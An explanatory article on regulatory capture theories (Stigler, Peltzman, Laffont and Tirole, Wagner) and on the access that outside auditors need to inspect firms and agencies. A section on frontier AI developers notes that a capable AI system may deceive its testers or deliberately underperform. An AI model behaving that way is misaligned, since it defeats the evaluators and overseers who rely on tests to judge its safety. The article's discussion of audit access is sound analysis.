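# Regulatory capture and outside auditors' access to regulated operations

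## Capture, oversight and access: the basic ideas

Regulatory capture is the repeated steering of a public agency's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry that the agency regulates or serves. Political scientists and economists have used the idea since the 1950s to explain why an agency that a legislature created to restrain an industry sometimes protects it instead. The public relies on agencies to vouch for things it cannot check for itself, such as the air in a mine or the soundness of a bank. When an industry steers the agency, that assurance is no longer reliable, and someone outside the agency has to check. Outsiders' access depends partly on law and partly on the consent of the people they want to examine.

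### Firm, agency and overseer

In a simple example, a factory sprays metal parts with solvent-based paint. The vapour harms workers, so a statute caps its concentration in the air. The company that owns the factory is the firm, and its sites, records, systems and staff are the regulated operations. A safety agency writes the detailed rules, sends inspectors and issues fines. An overseer is a body that checks the agency itself. Overseers include the legislature that wrote the statute and votes the budget, a national audit office, and an inspector general, an official who investigates a government department from a post within it.

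An outside auditor is a person or body that examines a firm or the agency regulating it, belongs to neither, and reports the findings. An engineer whom the firm lets into its spray hall can measure the vapour, but the measurements won't show whether the agency knew about it. A state auditor who opens the agency's files may find that the agency waived its last four inspections, but the description of the hall in those files comes from the firm. Showing that the agency favoured the firm requires evidence of both the hall's condition and what the agency knew and did about it.

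National audit offices have agreed on what they need to audit an agency. INTOSAI, their umbrella body, first endorsed the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) in 2007 ("SAI" stands for supreme audit institution). Under its principles, an audit office needs direct and free access to all necessary documents, the freedom to decide what its reports contain and when they appear, and staff who keep their distance from the bodies they audit. INTOSAI's members acknowledge in the preamble that no office meets every provision. According to PASAI's *Making SAI independence a reality*, many Commonwealth countries do not give their audit office full access to every body that spends public money, and some offices have difficulty reporting their results to the public. Unless legislation requires more, the declaration has audit offices examine how an agency carries out policy rather than the policy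 itself, so they can hardly report that the legislature gave an agency the wrong job.

### What counts as capture

The word "steering" implies intent, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make intent a requirement. They count a shift in policy as capture only if the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things: an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn; a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's; and intentional action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For the paint factory, these might be the legal vapour limit, a run of waivers that let factories exceed it, and a campaign by paint firms that preceded the waivers and plausibly explains them.

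On this view, a benefit to industry is weak evidence of capture. The agency may have drifted or made a mistake, or a rule that serves the public may also suit some firms. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large firms that had already met the US limits on cotton dust no longer pressed for changes to them, and inferred that the firms valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support could also explain the limits' stability.

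They admit that their standard will miss some real capture, and they accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. But cases usually lack proof of the industry's intent, and the evidence for that is in letters, meetings and internal plans that outsiders seldom see. When nobody has had access to these, a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that there was none.

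Capture also varies in strength and direction. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. Early writers worried about rules that kept new competitors out of a market. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They also discuss cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

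Firms can lawfully influence an agency without capturing it. They comment on draft rules, lobby, and sue, and they often know more about their machinery than the agency does. If a paint firm's engineer persuades the agency that a required sensor fails in humid air, the agency has learned something. Capture requires regulation to shift repeatedly against the public interest, which an industry can achieve without breaking any law.

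Capture can be hard to distinguish from incompetence. In decisions on permits or fines, an incompetent agency can be expected to err in both directions, and a captured one only in the industry's favour. This difference doesn't help with inspections, because an agency with two inspectors for nine hundred factories will miss violations but rarely invent them, so nearly all its errors will favour the industry. The shortage of inspectors may be an accident of the budget, or the industry may have lobbied for it.

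Some agencies favour an industry because the law tells them to. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means departing from their intent. By that measure Wildlife Services, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that controls animals harmful to farming, has a strong defence, because an official who kills coyotes for ranchers is carrying out the law. APHIS's *Legal Authorities of Wildlife Services* traces the agency's powers mainly to acts of 1931 and 1987. The U.S. Code's *Predatory and other wild animals* allows the Secretary of Agriculture to run a programme against "injurious animal species" and take any action he considers necessary. An older wording, reprinted by CustomsMobile, listed wolves, coyotes and prairie dogs by name, gave protecting livestock as a purpose, and allowed cooperation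 with private organisations.

The statutory yardstick has two weaknesses. First, it cannot detect capture of the legislature itself, which Carpenter and Moss count as capture. The economist George Stigler's classic examples, limits on truck weights and the licensing of occupations, were mostly the work of state legislatures. Second, it gives no clear result when a statute sets conflicting goals. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required one commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commission's successor as regulator. A lenient ruling might have reflected either capture or the commission's duty to encourage nuclear power, and nobody could tell which from the ruling alone. The NRC says that critics called the double mandate a conflict of interest, and that by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that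 the two duties belonged in different agencies. Congress then separated them.

### The five parts of access

An access right is a legal or contractual entitlement to enter premises, read records, use systems or question staff. Publishing the findings is a fifth part, because otherwise only the firm learns of them. The U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, a workplace safety statute, contains all five.

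| Part of access | What it lets an outsider do | Provision in the US statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry to premises | See the site and how people use it | Inspectors may enter any workplace "without delay and at reasonable times" |
| Records | Follow events over time | Employers must keep prescribed records, including records of injuries and toxic exposures, and make them available |
| Technical systems | Test what the equipment does | Inspectors may examine machines, devices and equipment |
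| Private talks with staff | Hear what people leave out in front of a manager | Inspectors may privately question owners, agents and employees |
| Publication | Tell workers, overseers and the public | The government may publish what it obtains, in summary or in detail |

These powers belong to government inspectors. Independent auditors have them only if another law or a contract grants them. The section's text also describes broader powers than inspectors now hold, because the Supreme Court has found part of it unconstitutional.

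Suppose an inspector with all five visits the paint factory. In the spray hall, she sees that the only vapour sensor hangs beside the fresh-air intake. The sensor log has gaps on many nights. She releases a test gas under the sensor and watches the software discard every reading above the legal limit as a fault. A night-shift operator tells her in private that the firm sprays at double speed after midnight. She publishes her findings, so the workers and the legislature can read them.

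Without entry, the auditor has a log that accurately records clean air and no reason to suspect the sensor's placement. Without records, she sees only one ordinary day. If she cannot test the software, the gaps in the log look like the result of a broken sensor, which is how the manager explains them. If the manager sits in on the interview, the operator reports nothing, and she never thinks to ask about the nights. The American statute lets an employer's representative accompany the inspector, so the separate right to question employees in private is important. If she cannot publish, her report goes only to the firm and the agency, and an agency that has been lenient for years has its own reason to shelve it.

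A good inspector can sometimes work around one gap in access, since the operator might mention the sensor. But a firm usually knows the terms of a visit beforehand and can keep the problem in the one place the inspector isn't allowed to look. Having four of the five parts of access can therefore be worth much less than four fifths of having them all.

Publishing a full audit report might expose a trade secret or help a burglar. Contracts deal with this by pairing a publication right, which lets the auditor publish findings without the audited party's approval, with a redaction right, which lets the audited party remove specified information first. A narrow redaction right protects information such as trade secrets, but a broad one effectively lets the audited party veto publication.

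### Money for services and money for reform

Agencies need money for two purposes, and the politics of each are different. Service money pays for what an agency delivers to the people it deals with, such as permits, advice or predator removal. Reform money pays for the monitoring, research and audit that an agency uses to find out whether its work succeeds and to change it if it doesn't.

Firms tend to defend the money an agency spends on serving them. Political scientists call it client politics when a programme greatly benefits a small group and its cost is spread thinly over everyone else. The paint firms want their permits quickly, so they will lobby for more permit clerks. A study of whether the permits protect anyone's lungs would help thousands of workers, but few of them will hear of it. It might also lead to stricter rules for the firms and embarrass the agency's managers. When budgets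 tighten, the study is easier to cut than the clerks. An agency can therefore grow for years and still lack the money to examine itself, and this shortfall does not show in its total budget.

This is an inference from the logic of client politics, which a scandal can disrupt for a time by suddenly winning reform many supporters. The nearest documented parallel concerns overseers. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) observes that a national audit office with a broad mandate may be unable to carry it out if it lacks funds. INTOSAI's remedy is to keep the executive from controlling the audit office's resources and to let the office appeal directly to the legislature when they fall short. This remedy protects the audit office but not the research budget inside the agency.

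### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, and includes companies that significantly extend an existing model's abilities. Anyone can try such a company's public product, but the paper gives several reasons why this leaves out much of what matters for safety. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to chosen customers. It may withhold details of its safeguards and of the threats it has studied because criminals could use them, and withhold other information to protect trade secrets. As systems grow more complex, it becomes harder to tell from a finished answer how the system produced it, and a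 capable system may deceive its testers or deliberately perform below its ability. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, which gives them a stake in wider access, but their reasons can be judged separately from that interest.

The same five parts of access apply to AI companies. Entry means working on the company's premises or watching a whole procedure there. Records include logs of training runs, incident reports and board minutes. Access to technical systems ranges from sending questions to a model, through testing a version without its safeguards, to examining its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Interviews serve the same purpose as in a factory. For publication, Brundage and colleagues propose a summary or redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. At the end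 of 2025, most assessors had only the access of an ordinary user.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models derive capture from assumptions about what firms and officials want. They can show how capture would work but not how often it occurs. Carpenter and Moss object that the simpler models make complete capture almost inevitable.

Case histories supply the people and documents that models leave out, but a vivid quotation can mislead. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because it would become more and more inclined to take the railroads' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and does not show what the Commission later did.

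Statistical studies cover many firms or agencies at once, but establishing cause with them is difficult. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in the American South, and concluded that rivals were using regulation to hurt their competitors. But the economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners will nearly always find some.

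Experiments are much better at establishing cause. A researcher who changes the pay or the rules for a random half of a group of auditors can see what the change did, though only for that trade in that place. Nobody can assign industries at random to capture a legislature. Statutes and contracts show what an auditor may do, but not whether anyone has used that power. The record of access to AI companies is short and depends heavily on the companies themselves. Participation has been mostly voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues report that assessors rely on the companies' goodwill and work under contracts that outsiders rarely see.

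## Theories of why an industry comes to steer its regulator

### Agencies that lose their first supporters

In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington published *The Marasmus of the ICC*, an article about the Interstate Commerce Commission. (Marasmus is a medical term for wasting away.) Huntington observed that an agency needs political supporters, because a legislature can easily cut the budget or powers of a body that nobody defends. Farmers, merchants and reformers had fought for railroad regulation in the 1880s and again in the early 1900s, but over the following decades most of them turned to other causes. The railroads still dealt with the Commission every day. They praised it in public and defended its independence, and Huntington argued that it had come to depend on them and to favour them over truckers and barge lines. He wanted Congress to abolish it as an independent agency.

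Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes a general life cycle for regulatory agencies, consisting of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. During gestation, a grievance builds for years until the legislature passes a law, usually a vague compromise. The young agency is zealous, but it has little experience, the firms have excellent lawyers, and the public assumes that the law has solved the problem. In maturity, the staff settle into precedent and routine and avoid fights that might lose them friends in Congress. By old age, the agency mainly wants to keep the industry stable and content. In Bernstein's account, firms gain influence by staying interested in the agency for longer than everyone else, with no need for bribes and little need for a plan.

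Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, gave an economic reason for the fading interest. A legislature makes law by bargaining among its members, and bargaining becomes much harder as more people take part, so a legislature can't handle more work by adding members. As its business grows, it hands more tasks to agencies and supervises each of them less. Posner pointed out that this would happen even if the legislature and the agency both served the public. An agency's decline with age could therefore result from capture or from well-intentioned neglect.

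Posner, a legal scholar, criticized the life cycle theory itself more harshly. The Commission's history seemed to him to be the reverse of the theory's order. Railroads had supported the original act of 1887 because secret discounts and other price discrimination were undermining their cartels, and some later amendments, such as the Hepburn Act, which let the Commission fix maximum rates, were tougher on them. (He conceded that other groups had also wanted the 1887 act, so the railroads' support doesn't settle whom it was meant to benefit.) By the time Huntington wrote, the Commission regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, which competed with one another, and a theory that "the industry" captures its agency can't predict which of the three would win. Posner also asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have stopped Congress from creating it.

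Bernstein's cycle partly answers that last question, since an industry can lose a public fight during a scandal and still win in the quiet years afterwards. But a railroad's large customers also stay interested through the quiet years, and Posner cited a good deal of evidence that agencies often serve customers instead of the regulated firms. Huntington and Bernstein did not explain why one lasting interest should beat another.

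### Regulation as a purchase

The Chicago economist George Stigler dropped the assumption that agencies start out free of industry control. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he claimed that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify the article with the idea.

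Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can force people to pay and forbid them to compete, and an industry may want four things from that power: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and legally enforced prices. He expected most industries to prefer limits on entry to cash, because new firms would enter to share a subsidy. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners took the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with new refiners.

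The sellers in this market are political parties, which need votes and money. Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quotas in an informed referendum, but that they have little reason to become informed. Suppose a rule on paint moves $100 million a year from 50 million households to five firms. Each household loses $2, too little to make learning about the rule worthwhile, while each firm gains $20 million. The firms also find it easier to organise. Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped pay for the campaign, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. Five firms can overcome this temptation more easily than millions of households can. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and he can't win an election on the mild approval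 of everyone who would have paid for the favours.

Stigler tested the theory on two sets of state laws, one of which limited the weight of trucks. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, because trucks competed less with railroads over long distances. The limits in 48 states followed this pattern, and the three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He reported that all three were statistically significant, but in his table the result for road quality falls well short of the usual threshold for six-wheel trucks.

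The other test used the year each state first licensed each of eleven occupations, such as barbers and dentists. Stigler expected states to license large and urban occupations earlier, since these have more votes and organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but Stigler wrote that the results were not robust, which he blamed on crude data. He also compared incomes in 1960, when licensed professions earned an average of $8,741 and unlicensed ones $5,768. But a licence raises incomes by keeping competitors out, so Stigler had to assume that the licensed professions had already earned more before licensing.

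This is decent evidence that organised groups affect what legislatures do, but much weaker evidence that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary calls that sentence an overclaim and lists it first among the article's weaknesses.

Posner thought Stigler's theory was the best available but complained that it could explain almost any outcome. An industry with few firms organises easily, but it can often fix prices privately, so it needs a regulator less. An industry with many firms has trouble getting them all to contribute, but it has more votes, and 10,000 firms giving $1 each raise as much as ten firms giving $1,000 each. The theory can therefore be used to explain an industry's success afterwards, whether the industry is concentrated or fragmented. Car manufacturing, with few firms and a great many employees who vote, once seemed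 to Posner the ideal industry for buying favourable rules, yet it failed to prevent safety and emission controls. He concluded that Stigler had listed relevant factors without providing a way to weigh them. He also found the theory hard to believe in its pure form, because it doesn't allow for a society that knows about interest groups and builds institutions, such as independent courts, to resist them.

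### Why the industry gets only part of what it wants

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, dealt with some of this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator sells to more than one buyer. Let p be the price that the regulator sets, π(p) the industry's profit at that price, and M(p, π) the regulator's political support, which falls as the price rises and grows as profit grows. The regulator raises the price until the support gained from the industry just balances the support lost among customers:

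(support per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per dollar of price) = (support lost per dollar of price)

Customers always resent a higher price, so the right-hand side is above zero, and the extra profit on the left must be too. At the monopoly price, however, profit has peaked, and a slightly higher price adds nothing to it. Peltzman's regulator therefore always sets a price below the monopoly price.

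Suppose, for example, that a paint company can make each tin for $20, and at a price of p dollars it sells (100 − p) thousand tins a year. Its profit is highest at $60, where it earns $1.6 million. If the regulator sets the price at $58, the firm loses only $4,000 and its customers gain $82,000. A regulator who wants any support from customers will make that cut. Further cuts cost the firm more. Going from $40 to $38 costs it $84,000 and gives customers $122,000. The regulator stops when the next cut would lose more support from the firm than it would gain from everyone else. That point depends on how well each side is organised.

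Peltzman predicted from this that a regulator could win the most support at the two extremes, by lowering prices in a monopoly or raising them in a fiercely competitive industry. That fits a pattern that had puzzled Posner, who noticed that heavily regulated industries tended to be either fragmented, like farming, or concentrated, like local telephone service. Peltzman also expected regulators to lean towards producers in a slump and consumers in a boom.

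The theory makes capture a matter of degree, but it also makes capture hard to detect from prices. A price below the monopoly level might come from a regulator who serves the public imperfectly, or from one who serves only himself and needs some customers' votes, and nobody observes M directly. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's later verdict that Stigler's captured regulator of 1971 was "overstated but highly provocative".

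The political scientist James Q. Wilson objected to treating the politics of all regulation as the same. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted programmes by who benefits and who bears the burden.

| | Cost falls on a few | Cost falls on many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Benefit goes to a few** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over workplace safety | Client politics: airlines gain protection from new competitors |
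| **Benefit goes to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: campaigners win safety rules for cars | Majoritarian politics: a broad public supports antitrust law |

Stigler's argument works best for client politics, where the people who pay barely notice. In interest-group politics, the industry faces an opponent as well organised as itself. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest case for Stigler, because a dispersed public beats a concentrated industry. Wilson credited such victories to skilled advocates, like the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who use a scandal or a disaster to mobilise people who would otherwise not take part. This accounts for the car safety rules that Posner found awkward, but it relies on personality and public opinion, which economists had hoped to leave out of their explanations. Advocates who have won their law may also move on to another cause and leave the new agency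 to deal with the industry without their support, much as Huntington and Bernstein described.

### Evidence that the agency can hide

Stigler and Peltzman argue that the industry gets what it wants because it has more political influence, but they say little about what the agency knows. Laffont and Tirole built a model around the agency's knowledge in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 paper whose final version was published in 1991. The model has a monopoly, an agency, and a Congress that wants the best overall result for society.

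1. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and the firm knows which. Managers can also cut costs by working harder, but outsiders can't see how hard they work.
2. Congress sees the final cost without knowing the reason for it. It needs the firm's product, so it must pay enough to keep even an inefficient firm running. An efficient firm can pass itself off as inefficient, reach the same cost with less effort, and keep the difference. This gain is its rent, R.
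3. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of the firm's technology and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof and claim to have found nothing, but it can't forge proof.
4. If the agency reports that the firm is efficient, Congress pays less and R disappears. The firm would therefore spend up to R on favours to keep the agency quiet.
5. Favours lose value on the way. The firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official something worth one dollar to him, where λ stands for the waste.
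6. Congress can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least R/(1 + λ) to the official.

An industry can influence its regulator through favours that are legal. Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon and the hope of a later job in the industry was more common. They also listed friendships, an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public, and pressure through elected officials whom the industry supports.

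As a simplified example, suppose R is $10 million and 30 cents of each dollar the firm spends on favours reaches the official as something he values. The firm can then offer him at most $3 million in value, so honesty must be worth at least that much to him. Its value could come from promotion, reputation and a clear conscience as well as pay.

Now add an outsider who sometimes exposes the deal. Laffont and Tirole's model contains no such person, and this step is an extension for illustration. Suppose that exposure happens half the time, that it wipes out the firm's rent, and that it costs the official $1 million in lost income and disgrace. Hiding the evidence is now worth only $5 million to the firm on average, which comes to $1.5 million in value for the official, and he must subtract an average loss of $0.5 million. Honesty has to be worth $1 million:

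0.3 × 0.5 × $10m − 0.5 × $1m = $1m

| Chance of exposure | Most the firm can offer, in value to the official | Official's average loss | What honesty must be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3m | $0 | $3m |
| One half | $1.5m | $0.5m | $1m |
| Three quarters | $0.75m | $0.75m | $0 |

In this example, such deals would be worthless even if an outsider missed a quarter of them. Most of the effect comes from the firm, which won't pay as much for a secret that may not last. With even odds of exposure and no penalty for the official, the figure would still fall from $3 million to $1.5 million. The weak point is the assumption that the chance of exposure is fixed. An official hiding evidence often controls the files that contain it, so he can lower the odds himself. Some reformers would therefore give a public-interest group the same access to information as the regulator, which is called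 tripartism. In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) let watchdog groups challenge the regulator at a hearing.

Congress can also protect itself by shrinking R. The rent depends on how much effort Congress demands from an inefficient firm: R = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ), where ψ(e) is the burden on managers of making effort e, and Δβ is the efficient firm's technological advantage. Each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so R grows with e. If Congress asks for less effort and comes closer to reimbursing whatever the firm spends, an efficient firm gains less by pretending to be inefficient and has less to bribe an official with. In the example, cutting R to $4 million would lower the required value of honesty to $100,000 when exposure happens half the time. However, costs and prices would be higher, because an inefficient firm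 would have little reason to improve.

In the model's solution, Congress always sets the reward high enough to keep the agency honest, so an investigator would find no bribes or job offers. The threat of capture still does harm, because it weakens incentives and Congress has to spend money on keeping the agency honest. The model is hard to test because Congress would weaken incentives somewhat even with a perfectly honest agency, since the agency sometimes finds nothing. An observer who sees a generous contract would have to know how generous it would have been with a perfectly honest agency.

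In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can help an interest group only by withholding proof from Congress, so a group has influence only if it benefits from Congress's ignorance. Customers who want more output at a lower price gain when Congress is well informed, so they have no influence however well they organise. Residents near a polluting plant may benefit from its ignorance, because a poorly informed Congress settles for less output and so for less pollution. When Congress adjusts its rules to stop these residents from colluding with the agency, it ends up demanding more effort from an inefficient firm, and the efficient firm's rent rises. Better organisation among the residents therefore makes an efficient polluter richer. The result can reverse if Congress is willing to shut down an inefficient plant, and the residents lose their influence if they want a clean-up that good information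 would help to deliver. Although fragile, the result undermines the idea that opposing pressure groups cancel each other out.

The assumption that Congress serves the public is too generous, as Laffont and Tirole admitted. They suggested reading "the agency" as the agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" as the remaining members. That reading allows for a captured committee, but not for an industry that has won over the whole legislature, where Stigler thought industries traded political support for favorable regulation.

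### Capture without a bargain

An official may also favour an industry without receiving anything for it. The law professor Wendy Wagner described one way this happens in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and a court may later strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. The law doesn't limit how long or technical the comments can be, so a firm that might sue has an incentive to submit all the studies, data and objections it can find. The agency's staff have to work through them. Groups that represent patients or residents often drop out because they can't afford the experts they would need to follow the argument, which leaves the agency to negotiate the details with the industry alone. Even if the staff are honest and reject most of what the firms say, every disputed point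 in the final rule may have been raised by the industry.

Laffont and Tirole describe an agency that knows something important and keeps quiet. Wagner describes nearly the reverse, an agency whose staff have too much to read, and rewarding them for honesty would not help. Access for outsiders would also do less good than in the example above, because a volunteer group allowed to see 10,000 pages of engineering data would still have to pay someone to understand them. Limiting the length of submissions or funding opposing experts would address the problem more directly. But the volume of comments alone can't establish capture, because some rules are complicated and a long submission may contain facts that the agency needs.

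James Kwak, a law professor, describes cultural capture, in which an industry shapes what officials believe through identity, status and relationships. His account appears in a chapter on the 2008 financial crisis in the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss. Regulators tend to accept the views of people they consider part of their own group, defer to those they see as more successful or intelligent, and find it hard to refuse people they meet socially. Before the crisis, many financial regulators had similar educations to the bankers they oversaw and shared their confidence that sophisticated markets could police themselves. A banker's argument could persuade such an official partly because of who was making it. The revolving door could strengthen this effect, since a former banker brings the industry's outlook to the regulator. It also fits Laffont and Tirole's model, where a future job is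 a favour.

Kwak's mechanisms are plausible, and psychologists have documented similar ones in other settings, but it is hard to show that they changed a decision. An official who trusted markets in 2005 may have learned to do so from an economics textbook, or got the job because a president shared that view. To separate these explanations, a researcher would want to compare officials with similar prior beliefs but different social ties to the industry, and such cases are rare.

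### Holding the theories to a standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss, in their *Introduction*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest is, that regulation shifted away from it, and that the industry intended the shift. According to The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they complain that most people who allege capture never try to establish a specific causal claim.

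Several of these theories do poorly on that test. In Bernstein's life cycle, the agency drifts towards the industry because nobody else is paying attention, and the industry need not have done anything to cause it. Kwak's account has the same problem, even though it appears in Carpenter and Moss's own book. A bank that hires admired former officials to win over their old colleagues would show intent, but a regulator who simply looks up to bankers would not. For Wagner's account, intent is easier to show than the shift, because firms do submit comments to change rules. Evidence is missing of what rule the agency would have written if both sides had been able to afford experts.

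The definition may put too much weight on intent. A mine with lax inspections is equally dangerous whether its owners planned the laxity or merely benefited from it. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy, since a ban on favours does nothing about an agency that drifted into laxity without a deal, and more money for research does little about one that made a deal.

Laffont and Tirole define the public interest and the industry's motive exactly, but by assumption, so anyone applying their model to a real agency has to establish both from other evidence. Stigler mostly avoided the question of the public interest and asked who gained from a regulation. He thought criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. Moss and Carpenter write in their conclusion that the older and more extreme diagnoses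 of capture no longer have compelling evidence behind them.

One of Stigler's own examples comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more. The public had an interest in weight limits because heavy trucks damage roads. But a truck that calls at a second station does no more damage to a mile of road, though it does compete with the railway that carries freight between the two stations. Road wear therefore can't explain the halving of the limit, which measures the shift away from the public interest. Stigler relied on the form of the rule itself as evidence of the railroads' intent, and he considered that evidence incontrovertible. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence of what the railroads did to get the rule.

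## Theories of who watches the agency

### Patrols and alarms

Stigler could study truck limits because the states printed them in their laws. But when an agency skips an inspection or accepts a doubtful reading, the only record may be in its own files. A legislature that wants to know about such decisions has to investigate or wait for somebody to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares these methods to police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it creates procedures that let citizens and organised groups inspect the agency's decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

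McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols, whose shortage critics of Congress had taken as a sign of neglect. Much of what a patrol examines is fine or concerns no voter. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) summarise the argument for alarms: legislators can claim more credit because a complaint comes from somebody who will be grateful for help, and interest groups bear the cost of monitoring. An agency that expects complaints may also behave well enough to avoid them, so a legislature that rarely intervenes isn't necessarily neglecting oversight.

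An agency's failures can harm people without their knowing it. A paint firm whose permit is three months late knows when it was due, what the delay has cost and which office is responsible. But a worker who breathes solvent for ten years may fall ill long afterwards, and she and her doctor may not connect the illness to the factory, let alone to the agency that waived its inspections.

Suppose an alarm works only if the harmed person notices the harm, connects it to the agency, complains to someone with power over the agency, and finds a legislator willing to act. If each step independently has a 50 percent chance, about 6 in 100 harms get a response. If each step has a 95 percent chance, as it might for a firm with a late permit, about 81 in 100 do. A legislature that relies on alarms will therefore hear mostly about slow permits and may sincerely conclude that slowness is the agency's main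 fault.

Hall and Miler (2008) wrote that political scientists had learned a good deal about oversight procedures but far less about why individual legislators decide to intervene, and that the procedures sometimes fail without such interventions. Every legislator can hope that a colleague will do the work. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe committees responding both to dissatisfied groups and to conspicuous failures such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Congress might never notice a less visible harm, such as slow poisoning across a thousand workplaces.

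In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed for oversight. But even a committee that holds many effective hearings can be limited to the complaints that reach it.

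Legislators also have to decide whether to believe a complaint. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and others who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. The assumption that fits may vary by agency. Legislators can easily check whether a permit is late, but checking a claim about solvent levels in 900 factories requires measurements that perhaps only the agency can supply.

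### Agencies that groups can monitor

Legislators can anticipate this problem when they decide which agencies to create. In Banks and Weingast's model (*The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, 1992), officials know more than politicians about facts that matter to policy and can exploit that advantage, but politicians expect this and design agencies accordingly. Interest groups have influence because they can tell politicians how an agency is performing. Politicians therefore favour agencies that an organised group can monitor, and one result is that agencies serve organised interests.

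A much simplified example shows why. Suppose two programmes are each worth $30 million a year to voters and cost $20 million to run properly. Only the agency knows the true cost, and if nobody checks, it will ask for $35 million. One programme issues permits. The firms know how long a permit takes, so with their help an audit costs $1 million. The other tracks solvent exposure, and since no outsider has any measurements, an audit costs $18 million.

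| Programme | Gain without an audit | Gain with an audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits | $30m − $35m = −$5m | $30m − $20m − $1m = $9m |
| Exposure tracking | $30m − $35m = −$5m | $30m − $20m − $18m = −$8m |

Legislators who care equally about firms and workers would create the permit programme and reject the other programme. This bias arises before an agency exists to capture, and without anyone lobbying for it. A researcher who studied only existing agencies would miss it, because the rejected programme leaves no records.

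The theory can't fully explain which agencies exist, because legislatures do sometimes create programmes for scattered beneficiaries, like the car safety rules that Wilson credited to skilled campaigners. It better explains what happens to such programmes later. Whitford (2008), in *A Test of the Political Control of Bureaucracies Under Asymmetric Information*, restates one of the theory's implications, that an agency may overstate or understate the size of a public problem when an audit costs too much. The agency has a reason to overstate the problem if it is looking for money, and to understate it if it has neglected the problem.

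### How the money for reform disappears

The economist William Niskanen expected agencies to be too large. As Miller and Moe describe his view, officials want the biggest budget they can get, and they are effectively the only ones who know what their services really cost. But even the managers of a large agency have to divide the money between services and reform. Suppose the paint agency has a budget of $100 million and spends $10 million of it on exposure surveys, research and audit. The legislature then cuts the total budget by $8 million.

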